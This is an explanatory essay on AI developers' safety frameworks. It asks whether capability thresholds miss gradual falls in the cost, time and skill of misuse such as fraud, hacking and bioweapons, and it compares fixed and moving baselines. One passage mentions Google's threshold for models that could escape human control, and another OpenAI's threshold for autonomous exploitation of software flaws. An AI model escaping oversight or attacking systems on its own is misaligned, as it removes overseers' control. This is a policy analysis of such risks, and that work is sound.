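# Do AI capability thresholds miss gradual falls in the cost, time and skill needed to cause harm?

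## How capability thresholds work and what they are said to miss

A frontier safety framework sets out which abilities in an AI developer's most advanced models could lead to severe harm, how the developer will test for them, and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by mid-2024, and at a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability, defined in advance, at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. The most common concerns are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation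 of AI research itself. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and describe their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to define tiers of risk by what a model can do.

Critics think AI could enable a good deal of harm without crossing capability thresholds. Some people can already commit fraud, break into computer networks or make a chemical weapon. If AI makes these acts steadily cheaper, faster and easier, many more people may commit them, even if no model gains an ability that its developer had marked as dangerous. Whether this criticism is right depends partly on what a threshold measures and what it holds fixed.

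### From threat model to release decision

A capability threshold is the condition in a conditional promise. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Holden Karnofsky called this kind of promise an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if it needs time to put them there. His detailed example is a model that advises a would-be terrorist.

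The developer starts from a threat model, a plausible route from the AI system to the harm. For example, few people know how to make a biological weapon. Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome, and very few of those would want to. A model that advised as well as a human expert would make the missing knowledge available to anyone who did want to.

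Next the developer defines the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. The imagined actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice gives this person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Money and time are fixed, and only the expertise the model supplies varies. If a later model let a trained biologist, who could have made the weapon anyway, do so for $5,000 in three weeks, the definition would not cover that change.

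Testing whether a model has reached a capability threshold is harder than defining the threshold. The ideal experiment would have novices work on a real weapon, some with the model and some without, but nobody can run it. Developers can use harmless laboratory tasks instead, but more often they have used sets of questions far easier than the real task. A model that fails these easier tests is presumably far from the capability threshold, but one that passes may or may not be near it. Developers therefore set an alert threshold, a test result below the capability threshold, to get an early warning. Under its first policy, Anthropic planned to test whenever effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer between the alert threshold and the level of real concern. The buffer was wider than the testing interval so that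 a model would not cross it between two tests.

Once the alert comes, the "then" half requires the developer to ensure that determined users cannot get the dangerous advice from the model. The developer must also keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who has them can remove the protections. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model and, in Karnofsky's version, should not even store it.

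A recent case at OpenAI shows how a threshold can trigger restrictions. The company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August OpenAI concluded it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models, and a hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI cited both Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as reasons.

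Looking back after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that pre-set capability levels had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic put the safeguards in place as a precaution.

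### Why developers settled on capabilities

The first company thresholds came with little explanation of the method behind them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) tried to explain how to choose them. (Karnofsky disclosed being married to Anthropic's president and having a financial interest in the company.) Karnofsky argues that a good tripwire rests on a plausible threat model, calls for safeguards that take a long time to prepare, and might be crossed fairly soon. The tripwire should also be concrete enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. Finally, the capability must carry a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.

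Karnofsky arrives at six candidate tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for novices and one for state programmes. Two concern cyberattacks, one for raising a middling state's hackers to the level of the best and one for greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software flaws. The other two are a dramatic rise in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky measures persuasion by its effect per dollar and the work on software flaws by its pace, so a developer can define a tripwire in terms of cost or speed.

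The damage bar, though, excludes much of what concerns the critics. Karnofsky left out fraud at scale because early cases might lead banks to spend more on detection before the losses grew very large. The Carnegie Endowment primer concedes more generally that if-then commitments may be a poor fit for risks that build up over many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better. That concession covers only part of the criticism, because falling barriers might also bring a single catastrophic act within reach of many more people, and tripwires exist to prevent that kind of harm.

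Developers could have used compute thresholds instead of capability thresholds. A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. It is easy to measure, but *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, treats it as a first filter at best. This is because better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and some large models have only benign abilities.

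A risk threshold goes straight to the harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Written out, with X for the damage and Y for the permitted rise, the rule is

P(damage of at least X, with the system) − P(damage of at least X, without it) ≤ Y.

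Koessler and colleagues regard this as the more principled approach. But because nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, they advise developers to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and to use risk thresholds to help set them. Aviation regulators can cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail, but AI developers have no comparable data or understanding.

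Both probabilities in the formula depend on how many people would attempt the crime, what means they have and how willing they are. A risk threshold would therefore capture the change if a system made an existing crime cheap enough for thousands of new offenders, whereas a capability threshold would do so only if its definition included cost. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people use a system after release. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which questioned 166 experts in autumn 2024, found general agreement that some thresholds should be based on factors other than the model.

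### Barriers, uplift and the actor pool

In an invented example, criminals trick a company into paying a false invoice. Three skilled people once needed a working week, 120 hours in total, to study the firm, imitate a supplier's letters, build a fake website and answer queries. Now one untrained person with an AI system does it all in an hour. This type of fraud is old, and a model would have passed a test of whether it can write a convincing invoice long before the work shrank to an hour.

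A barrier is anything an actor must supply to cause a given harm. In this example, the barriers are the 120 hours of labour, the money to pay for them, and the skill. Uplift is how much an AI system improves an actor's ability to do something, compared with a stated baseline. The old team's uplift is a 120-fold saving in labour, while the newcomer's is the ability to succeed where they would otherwise fail. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for hacking, using "throughput uplift" for greater scale and speed and "capability uplift" for enabling more actors to launch sophisticated attacks. Both kinds of uplift are specific to an actor. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from CSIS, another US think tank, measures a dangerous capability by how much closer it moves a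 particular actor toward a specified harm.

The actor pool is the people or groups who want to cause a given harm and can overcome every barrier to it. If the invoice fraud also needs a bank account that the police cannot trace, and only fifty would-be fraudsters can get one, the pool stays at fifty however little time the work takes.

### The argument in five premises

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which has capability thresholds of its own, give one of the clearest statements of the criticism, which they call the "cost collapse argument". They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it could drastically cut the money, time or expertise that some stages of an attack used to demand. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object that many cyber thresholds rest solely on capability benchmarks or narrow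 scenarios. They open with a criminal of limited technical skill who, in early 2025, used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations within a month. The full cost collapse argument, extended beyond hacking, needs five premises.

1. Developers' frameworks react to new model abilities and not to falling barriers. The evidence is the text of the frameworks, read clause by clause, and the record of what has triggered safeguards so far. The name "capability threshold" does not decide the matter. OpenAI, for one, reserves its Critical level for unprecedented routes to severe harm, but its High level takes in abilities that amplify existing ones.

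2. A steady fall in barriers can greatly enlarge the actor pool. This depends on how many would-be offenders stand just short of the money, time and skill that an act now demands. The relevant evidence is economic: how goods and techniques spread as they get cheaper, and how means are distributed among people who intend harm.

3. The barriers of cost, time and skill are in fact falling. This calls for repeated measurements of the same act, such as the price of an attempt, the hours it takes, and how often novices succeed with and without AI. Incident reports help less than one might expect. The extortion case shows that an unskilled person succeeded, but not what the same campaign would have cost a year earlier. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, observes that once some model reaches a given level of performance, the cost of replicating that level falls dramatically.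 That is evidence about the price of AI, which is only one part of the price of a crime.

4. No other barrier holds the harm back. Here the evidence comes from step-by-step studies of attacks and from plots that failed, and it may differ from one harm to the next. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, holds that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. CSIS, on the other hand, points out that a model can guide laboratory work but cannot replace the biological materials.

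5. Someone could measure the fall early enough to act on it. What counts is how far a measurement runs ahead of the harm, set against the time that safeguards take to build. Rodriguez and colleagues propose to track the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track consumer prices to measure inflation. Anthropic's trouble with slow laboratory trials suggests how such a measurement could come too late.

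If the premise about measurement is false, thresholds might still leave a dangerous gap, but a new indicator would not close it. The premise about other barriers can be true for some harms and not others, so the argument might work for fraud but not for biological weapons.

### Two neighbouring complaints

Some critics of current frameworks think the thresholds are too high and should be set, for example, at a 1 percent chance of success instead of 10. A lower threshold brings in safeguards earlier, which may reduce the effect of a later fall in cost because the protections will already be in place. But a model still crosses the threshold only once. A developer worried about invoice fraud could set the threshold at the first convincing fake invoice, but it would then trigger no further safeguards as the time needed for the work fell from a week to a day and then to an hour.

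Others complain that companies do not keep to their thresholds. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it revised its policy in February 2026. They report that one of the company's reasons was that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a problem of incentives and enforcement, and a cost indicator tied to equally expensive safeguards would create the same temptation. OpenAI's pause over Astra is evidence that a company will sometimes act on a threshold at real expense to itself, but it does not show whether such a threshold would register a fraud that now takes an hour.

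## What current frameworks say about cost, time and skill

Most current thresholds for weapons and hacking describe a barrier of some kind, usually skill. Money and time appear less often, and developers put figures on them only in thresholds for automated AI research. The first premise of the cost collapse argument, that developers' frameworks react to new model abilities and not to falling barriers, is therefore false if taken literally. The critics have a better case about what happens later, when a harmful act becomes cheaper even though no model has become more capable.

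### Which barriers the thresholds name

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by the expertise that a model supplies. A model crosses the first, for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second, for novel weapons, assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses it if the team no longer needs to recruit a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. The team's budget is fixed in advance, as in Karnofsky's tripwire, so a fall in the project's cost alone would not move a model across this threshold.

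OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also defines its High threshold for biology by skill. A model reaches it by meaningfully helping "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create known threats. The High threshold for cybersecurity concerns labour. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI is concerned here about a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, as are the critics.

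OpenAI goes further by including cost in its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. A danger must be "net new", meaning that the outcome could not be achieved at that scale, by that actor or "for that cost" with the tools of around 2021. A harm that was already possible can therefore qualify if AI lowers its cost.

It is less clear how much labour a model must save to count as removing a bottleneck. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the framework appeared, objects that the cyber threshold requires automation, although AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. The threshold can be read more broadly, because OpenAI introduces automation with the word "including". Still, a tool that let a hacking team do five times as much work would ease the bottleneck without removing it, and OpenAI gives no figure for deciding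 whether that would meet the threshold. The same critique regards this kind of misuse as fairly low-stakes when the developer controls access to the model, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before it grows, and the developer can then withdraw the model.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of February 2025 sets its cyber threshold at a model that would enable a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to find valuable new software flaws and automate their exploitation. A model meets the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy one.

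Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, describes the actor in its CBRN threshold by resources instead of education. A model reaches the threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Google does not say how much money a medium-resourced actor has. The table lists the main thresholds in the three companies' current frameworks.

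| Threshold | Barrier named | Figure given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Skill (basic technical background) | None |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Skill (scarce specialists) | Only for the actor: millions of dollars, hundreds of specialists |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Money, or pace of progress | Within a factor of 5 of human cost, or double the pace |
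| OpenAI: biology, High | Skill (novices) | None |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Labour (bottlenecks to scaling) | None |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, Critical | Time, or skill | One-fifth of the time needed in 2024 |
| Google: CBRN weapons | Resources | None |
| Google: cyberattacks | None | None |
| Google: automated AI research | Money | "Approximately comparable" to human cost |

OpenAI's entries may soon be out of date. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was under way. OpenAI described changes concerning monitoring, alignment and security during training, but did not mention the cost of attacks.

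### How Google's cyber threshold lost its cost terms

The table's only blank row once had the most explicit language on cost. In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) set one cyber threshold at full automation of opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organizations, and another at enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure. It mentioned cost only in the explanation, where it observed that people with limited expertise could already attack poorly defended organizations, but that automation would make such attacks much cheaper and allow them at scale.

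Nine months later, Google DeepMind (2025) moved cost into the threshold definitions in version 2.0. A model would reach the threshold for attacks on poorly defended organizations if it could "drastically reduce the cost" of carrying them out from start to finish. For high-impact attacks, the reduction in cost or resources had to be "of an order of magnitude or more". The definition no longer mentioned amateurs. The company explained that fairly well-resourced attackers could hit critical businesses, governments and infrastructure while spending less, and might therefore do so much more often.

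Here a developer has adopted the cost collapse argument as a threshold. Suppose a skilled team needed $400,000 to attack a power company without the model and $40,000 with it. The team could have attacked anyway, so a test of whether the model enabled something new would find nothing new, but the model would still have crossed the threshold in version 2.0.

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) dropped both cost terms. It replaced the earlier pair of cyber thresholds with a single one, which a model reaches by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". There is no longer a separate threshold for cheap attacks on poorly defended organizations. Version 3.1 (April 2026) kept the new definition and raised the recommended security level for the weights of a model that meets it.

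Neither document gives a reason for the change. Version 3.0 only lists the dates of earlier versions, and the change log in version 3.1 covers other matters, such as tighter security and a new glossary. Anthropic did give a reason when it rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. It said it wanted to track the threat model of concern better, but did not elaborate.

Google's new wording may be less of a retreat than it looks. In a simple case, the expected harm from a type of attack is

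expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

If criminals attempt 20 attacks a year, one in ten succeeds and each success does $500 million of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. If a lower cost raises attempts to 60 and nothing else changes, the expected harm rises to $3 billion. A fall in cost therefore counts under the new definition, as long as it leads to more attacks. That is arguably a better test than version 2.0, under which a tenfold fall in cost would have counted even if nobody took advantage of it.

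The new definition is harder to apply. Under version 2.0, an evaluator had to estimate what an attack costs with and without the model, which Rodriguez and colleagues were proposing to measure. Under version 3.1, the evaluator must also estimate how many more people would attack at the lower cost, then decide whether the additional harm is severe. Google does not quantify "severe". An outsider could have disputed a claim that costs had fallen only fivefold, but would find it much harder to dispute a judgement that the additional expected harm was not severe.

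Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced a lower tier, the "tracked capability level", for harm that is significant but not severe. So far, Google has defined these levels only for CBRN weapons and for models that could escape human control, though it may add others. The tier therefore doesn't yet cover cheaper attacks on small organizations, which might otherwise fit it.

### Cost and time in thresholds for AI research

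Automated AI research is the one area where developers still state costs openly. The first version of Google's framework described a model that could automate AI research "at a fraction of human labor costs". Version 2.0 changed this to a cost competitive with that of people who use AI tools. Since version 3.0, the test has been whether a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a roughly comparable all-inclusive cost. Anthropic's threshold is more exact, and one way to cross it is for models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the human cost. OpenAI uses time instead, and one sign that a model has reached its Critical level is that it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

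A model can cross a threshold written like Anthropic's just by becoming cheaper to run. Suppose a model could do everything Anthropic's researchers do, but at ten times what they cost. It would not meet the threshold. If the price of running it then fell by half, it would meet the threshold with no gain in ability. A developer could write a threshold for cyberattacks in the same way, and Google DeepMind roughly did so in version 2.0 of its framework.

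The difference may be partly because a developer knows what its own researchers cost and how fast they work. Google says it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use information about its own progress to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. It has no comparable records for a ransomware gang. But Google DeepMind named a tenfold reduction in 2025 without such records, so their absence cannot be the whole explanation.

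### What sets off a new assessment

A threshold that accounts for cost is of little use unless someone retests models against it when the cost falls. Early frameworks tied testing to training. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. A model that had finished training would meet neither condition, even if it later became much cheaper to use.

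Google now assesses every new frontier model against its thresholds before first releasing it outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It assesses a later version of the same model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google believes this increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Whether a fall in price leads to a new assessment depends on what caused the fall.

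- *A price cut on an existing model.* The model is unchanged, so neither condition is met and the text requires no assessment, even if the price falls by 90 percent.
- *A cheaper version from the same foundational training run.* Google counts this as a version of the same model. If it is no more capable than its predecessor, no full assessment is required.
- *A cheaper model from a new training run.* If its abilities are close to those of Google's best models, it counts as a new frontier model and Google must assess it. If they are well below, Google "may" check whether an assessment is needed.

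Google therefore examines some cheaper models. But if it judges a cheaper model by ability alone, it will reach the same result as for an older, more expensive model with the same ability. The lower price would matter only if the evaluators included it in their estimate of expected harm, which the framework permits but does not require.

Version 3.0 of Google's framework listed "efficiency" among the areas Google examined when deciding whether a model had changed enough to need another assessment. This was the closest the procedure came to considering cost, although "efficiency" may have meant only speed or computing cost, and Google never made it a sufficient reason for an assessment. The corresponding passage in version 3.1 omits efficiency and mentions a model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its results on general capability benchmarks.

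Anthropic relies more on scheduled reports. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report on all its publicly available models, which must discuss any consideration material to the risk. A report could therefore address a price cut within six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. A new model with equal ability at a tenth of the price would not by itself require an analysis before the next regular report.

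OpenAI measures the capabilities it tracks at each deployment its framework covers, and reviews its list of tracked dangers periodically or when it learns something significant. Evidence that attacks had become much cheaper might well count as significant, but OpenAI does not name it as a reason for review. Such a review would concern the list, not a particular model already on the market.

Developers can also learn from misuse. Google may update its risk assessments and safeguards based on monitoring after release, including incident reports, and it considers how often related events have happened. If a lower price led to a wave of attacks, Google would most likely notice it this way. That may be soon enough for crimes that start small and spread, but it is poor protection against a single biological attack, because the first incident could be catastrophic.

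### Harms below the bar

Much of the harm critics have in mind is outside the frameworks, however much its cost falls. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Criminals would have to commit two million invoice frauds, each costing the victim $50,000, to cause $100 billion of damage.

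Even two million frauds might not qualify, because OpenAI also requires a tracked harm to be either "instantaneous", meaning that people feel its effects at once, or impossible to remedy. Fraud probably meets neither condition because banks can respond as the losses build up, which is also why Karnofsky left it out. Under one of OpenAI's criteria, then, a familiar harm counts as new if the cost of causing it has fallen far enough, but the other criterion tends to exclude harms that grow gradually as that cost falls.

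Anthropic sets a still higher bar, defining catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Its current table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, so a fall in the cost of hacking would not in itself move a model across any of them. Google also offers little on fraud. Its threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory, concerns models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The threshold does not depend on how cheaply a model can deceive one more accounts clerk, and the harm must again be severe.

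The companies still regulate fraud outside the frameworks that exclude it. OpenAI addresses lesser harms through other safety measures, Anthropic through its usage policy, and Google through its wider responsibility practices. A critic who wants the frameworks to cover fraud must therefore explain why these measures are inadequate. The measures do not include a threshold that obliges the developer to act.

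### The European and Californian rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to describing the problem as the critics do. For both CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, the risk that signatories must assess includes a significant lowering of barriers to entry for malicious actors. The code also calls for them to consider the potential number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse a model.

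The code's risk tiers are more conventional and are based on what a model can do. Signatories may add risk estimates or other measures, so a company could include the cost of an attack but does not have to.

Signatories must also update their assessment if they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because the way people use the model has materially changed. A steep price cut that brought in millions of new users could arguably qualify. Google's two conditions for reassessing a model also refer to undermining the case for acceptable risk, but only through an increase in capability. A signatory may therefore have to reassess a model under the code when its own framework would not require it.

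The code has also affected which harms companies write about. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to show how the company meets the European and Californian requirements, includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no such category, even though the company describes it as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as applying the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

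California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk without reference to cost or barriers to entry. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have played one of a few roles, such as giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, or committing a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. Using a model to run hundreds of cheap frauds falls outside the definition because a human is directing the model and because no single fraud comes near $1 billion. The law also lets developers choose what their own thresholds measure.

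### How far the first premise holds

The best-documented cases of stronger safeguards so far fit the premise that capability thresholds miss gradual falls in cost, time and skill. Anthropic's precautions in biology and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra both followed evidence of what a model might be able to do. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical level for cybersecurity. Price and labour costs played no part in either decision. This is weak evidence, though, because developers who test for abilities will mostly find evidence about abilities rather than costs.

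The frameworks support a narrower claim than the one critics usually make. Developers do respond when the skill needed to cause harm falls, at least the first time it falls to the level they have named, and OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity also covers falls in the labour needed. If only the money or time needed falls, that can count toward Google's cyber threshold only through an estimate of expected harm, which Google leaves to its own evaluators. None of the three companies has committed to reassessing a model already on the market because using it, or committing a crime with it, has become cheaper.

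## Which baseline a model is compared with

A developer that assesses every model it releases can still miss a gradual fall in barriers, depending on what it compares each model with. A fixed baseline is the situation at a set date, such as the tools people had in 2023. A moving baseline is what other models and tools already allow when the developer runs its tests. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what is already available, so it is measured against a moving baseline, although some writers also use the term for comparisons with a fixed one. Because a moving baseline includes earlier releases, each model can add little enough risk to pass a test, even if the total increase across several releases would fail it.

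### Eight small steps

Suppose the false-invoice fraud takes 120 hours of work without AI. Over a few years, several companies release eight models between them, and each makes the fraud 1.5 times easier than the best tool already available, meaning it takes two-thirds as long. Every company requires stronger safeguards for a model that makes the fraud at least twice as easy.

| Release | Hours needed | Times easier than the previous best | Times easier than without AI |
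|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 53 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 36 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 24 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 11 | 1.5 | 11.4 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.5 | 25.6 |

No model reaches the factor of 2 when compared with the previous best, so none needs stronger safeguards. But eight successive improvements of 1.5 times multiply to a factor of about 26 (1.5⁸). The second model would already have reached the threshold if compared with the fixed baseline of 120 hours, because 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

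With a moving baseline, the result also depends on how often companies release models. If only the fourth and eighth models had come out, each would have made the fraud about five times easier than before, and both would have needed stronger safeguards, even though the fraud would have ended up exactly as easy as it did with the more frequent releases. A company that releases often can therefore stay below the threshold without trying to.

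Small steps are also harder to measure. If a test is accurate only to within a factor of 1.5 either way, a true 1.5-fold gain could measure as anything from no change to 2.25-fold. The total 26-fold gain would measure between 17-fold and 38-fold, which is clearly more than no change.

A fixed baseline would still need several thresholds, because a single threshold triggers safeguards only once. For instance, the fourth, sixth and seventh models would cross further thresholds set at 4, 8 and 16 times.

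The moving baseline measures the difference one company's decision makes. If the eighth company withholds its model, the fraud will take seven hours instead of five. But no company ever decides about the whole fall from 120 hours to five.

### Two baselines in one framework

Current frameworks often use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a moving one to decide how much protection it needs. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns work that would "otherwise" require a world-leading specialist. A footnote explains that "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model could therefore cross the threshold even if it only matched a rival's. Similarly, OpenAI uses the tools of around 2021 as the baseline for "net new" dangers, and Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI.

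A company may consider rivals' models when it chooses its safeguards. Version 3.0 of Google's framework allowed the company to adjust its recommended security if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

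These competitor clauses are fairly new. Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose first frameworks had no such clause, each added one within the next six months. By October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks referred to rivals' models in some way, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit.

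Meta's clause, from February 2025, went furthest. A model met its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. On a literal reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would meet the threshold, because a terrorist could use the other one. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law, in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold all five liable.

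### Risk creep and the cost of a fixed baseline

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, uses the term "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) for a series of models that each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a lot. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, warns that shifting baselines could hide a rise in absolute risk, and that developers use different baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that each developer at least make clear whether its baseline is pre-AI or post-AI.

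The Frontier Model Forum also sees drawbacks in fixed baselines. A company that kept to 2023 standards could be at a disadvantage if its rivals used weaker safeguards, and might be unable to keep doing so without industry-wide rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If banks began to check every new supplier's account by phone, the invoice fraud might take 300 hours without AI instead of 120, and the old baseline would be out of date.

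The second drawback is easier to fix. A baseline can move with defences and published knowledge but leave out other companies' AI models. Anthropic took this approach in its first policy and said it did so to avoid a race to the bottom. In the fraud example, the baseline would rise to 300 hours when the banks changed their procedures but would not fall each time a rival released a better model.

A baseline without AI becomes harder to measure over time, because fewer people work without AI and search engines now include it. It can instead be estimated from historical records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to use past frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement to estimate what the risk would be without language models, and then how to estimate what the models add.

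The first drawback, the handicap to careful companies, is the main reason developers give for moving baselines. The Forum suggests that companies could commit to safeguards at least as strict as the industry's current standard and share enough information for others to check that they comply. This would keep any one company from having weaker safeguards than the rest, but the standard could still become less strict.

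### The case for marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that open models, whose weights anyone can download, should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. It argues that researchers disagreed about misuse partly because they were studying different parts of the problem under different assumptions. Under its framework, the analyst identifies a specific threat, then assesses the risk and defences that exist without open models. The analyst then asks how much risk releasing the weights would add, how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and how uncertain the answer is. If a fraudster can already find a convincing supplier's letter with a search engine, showing that an open model can write one is very little evidence of added risk.

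Kapoor and colleagues applied this to cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harms, and found the research of the time insufficient to establish the marginal risk. They were criticizing confident claims of danger, but their finding did not show that the models were safe either.

They compared AI with "pre-existing technologies". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, also compared AI with earlier technologies such as search engines. Both arguments show why an evaluator needs a baseline, but not that it should include last month's AI model. A fixed baseline from before modern AI would satisfy both.

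Newer proposals compare models with each other. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends lighter measures for open models well below the level of the best closed ones. But closed models often have safeguards that stop criminals from using their most dangerous abilities, so an open model two years behind might still be the best tool a criminal can use. The comparison would then understate what its release adds, because the baseline includes abilities that criminals can't use.

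Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, subject to the competitor clause. In defending version 3, Anthropic argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

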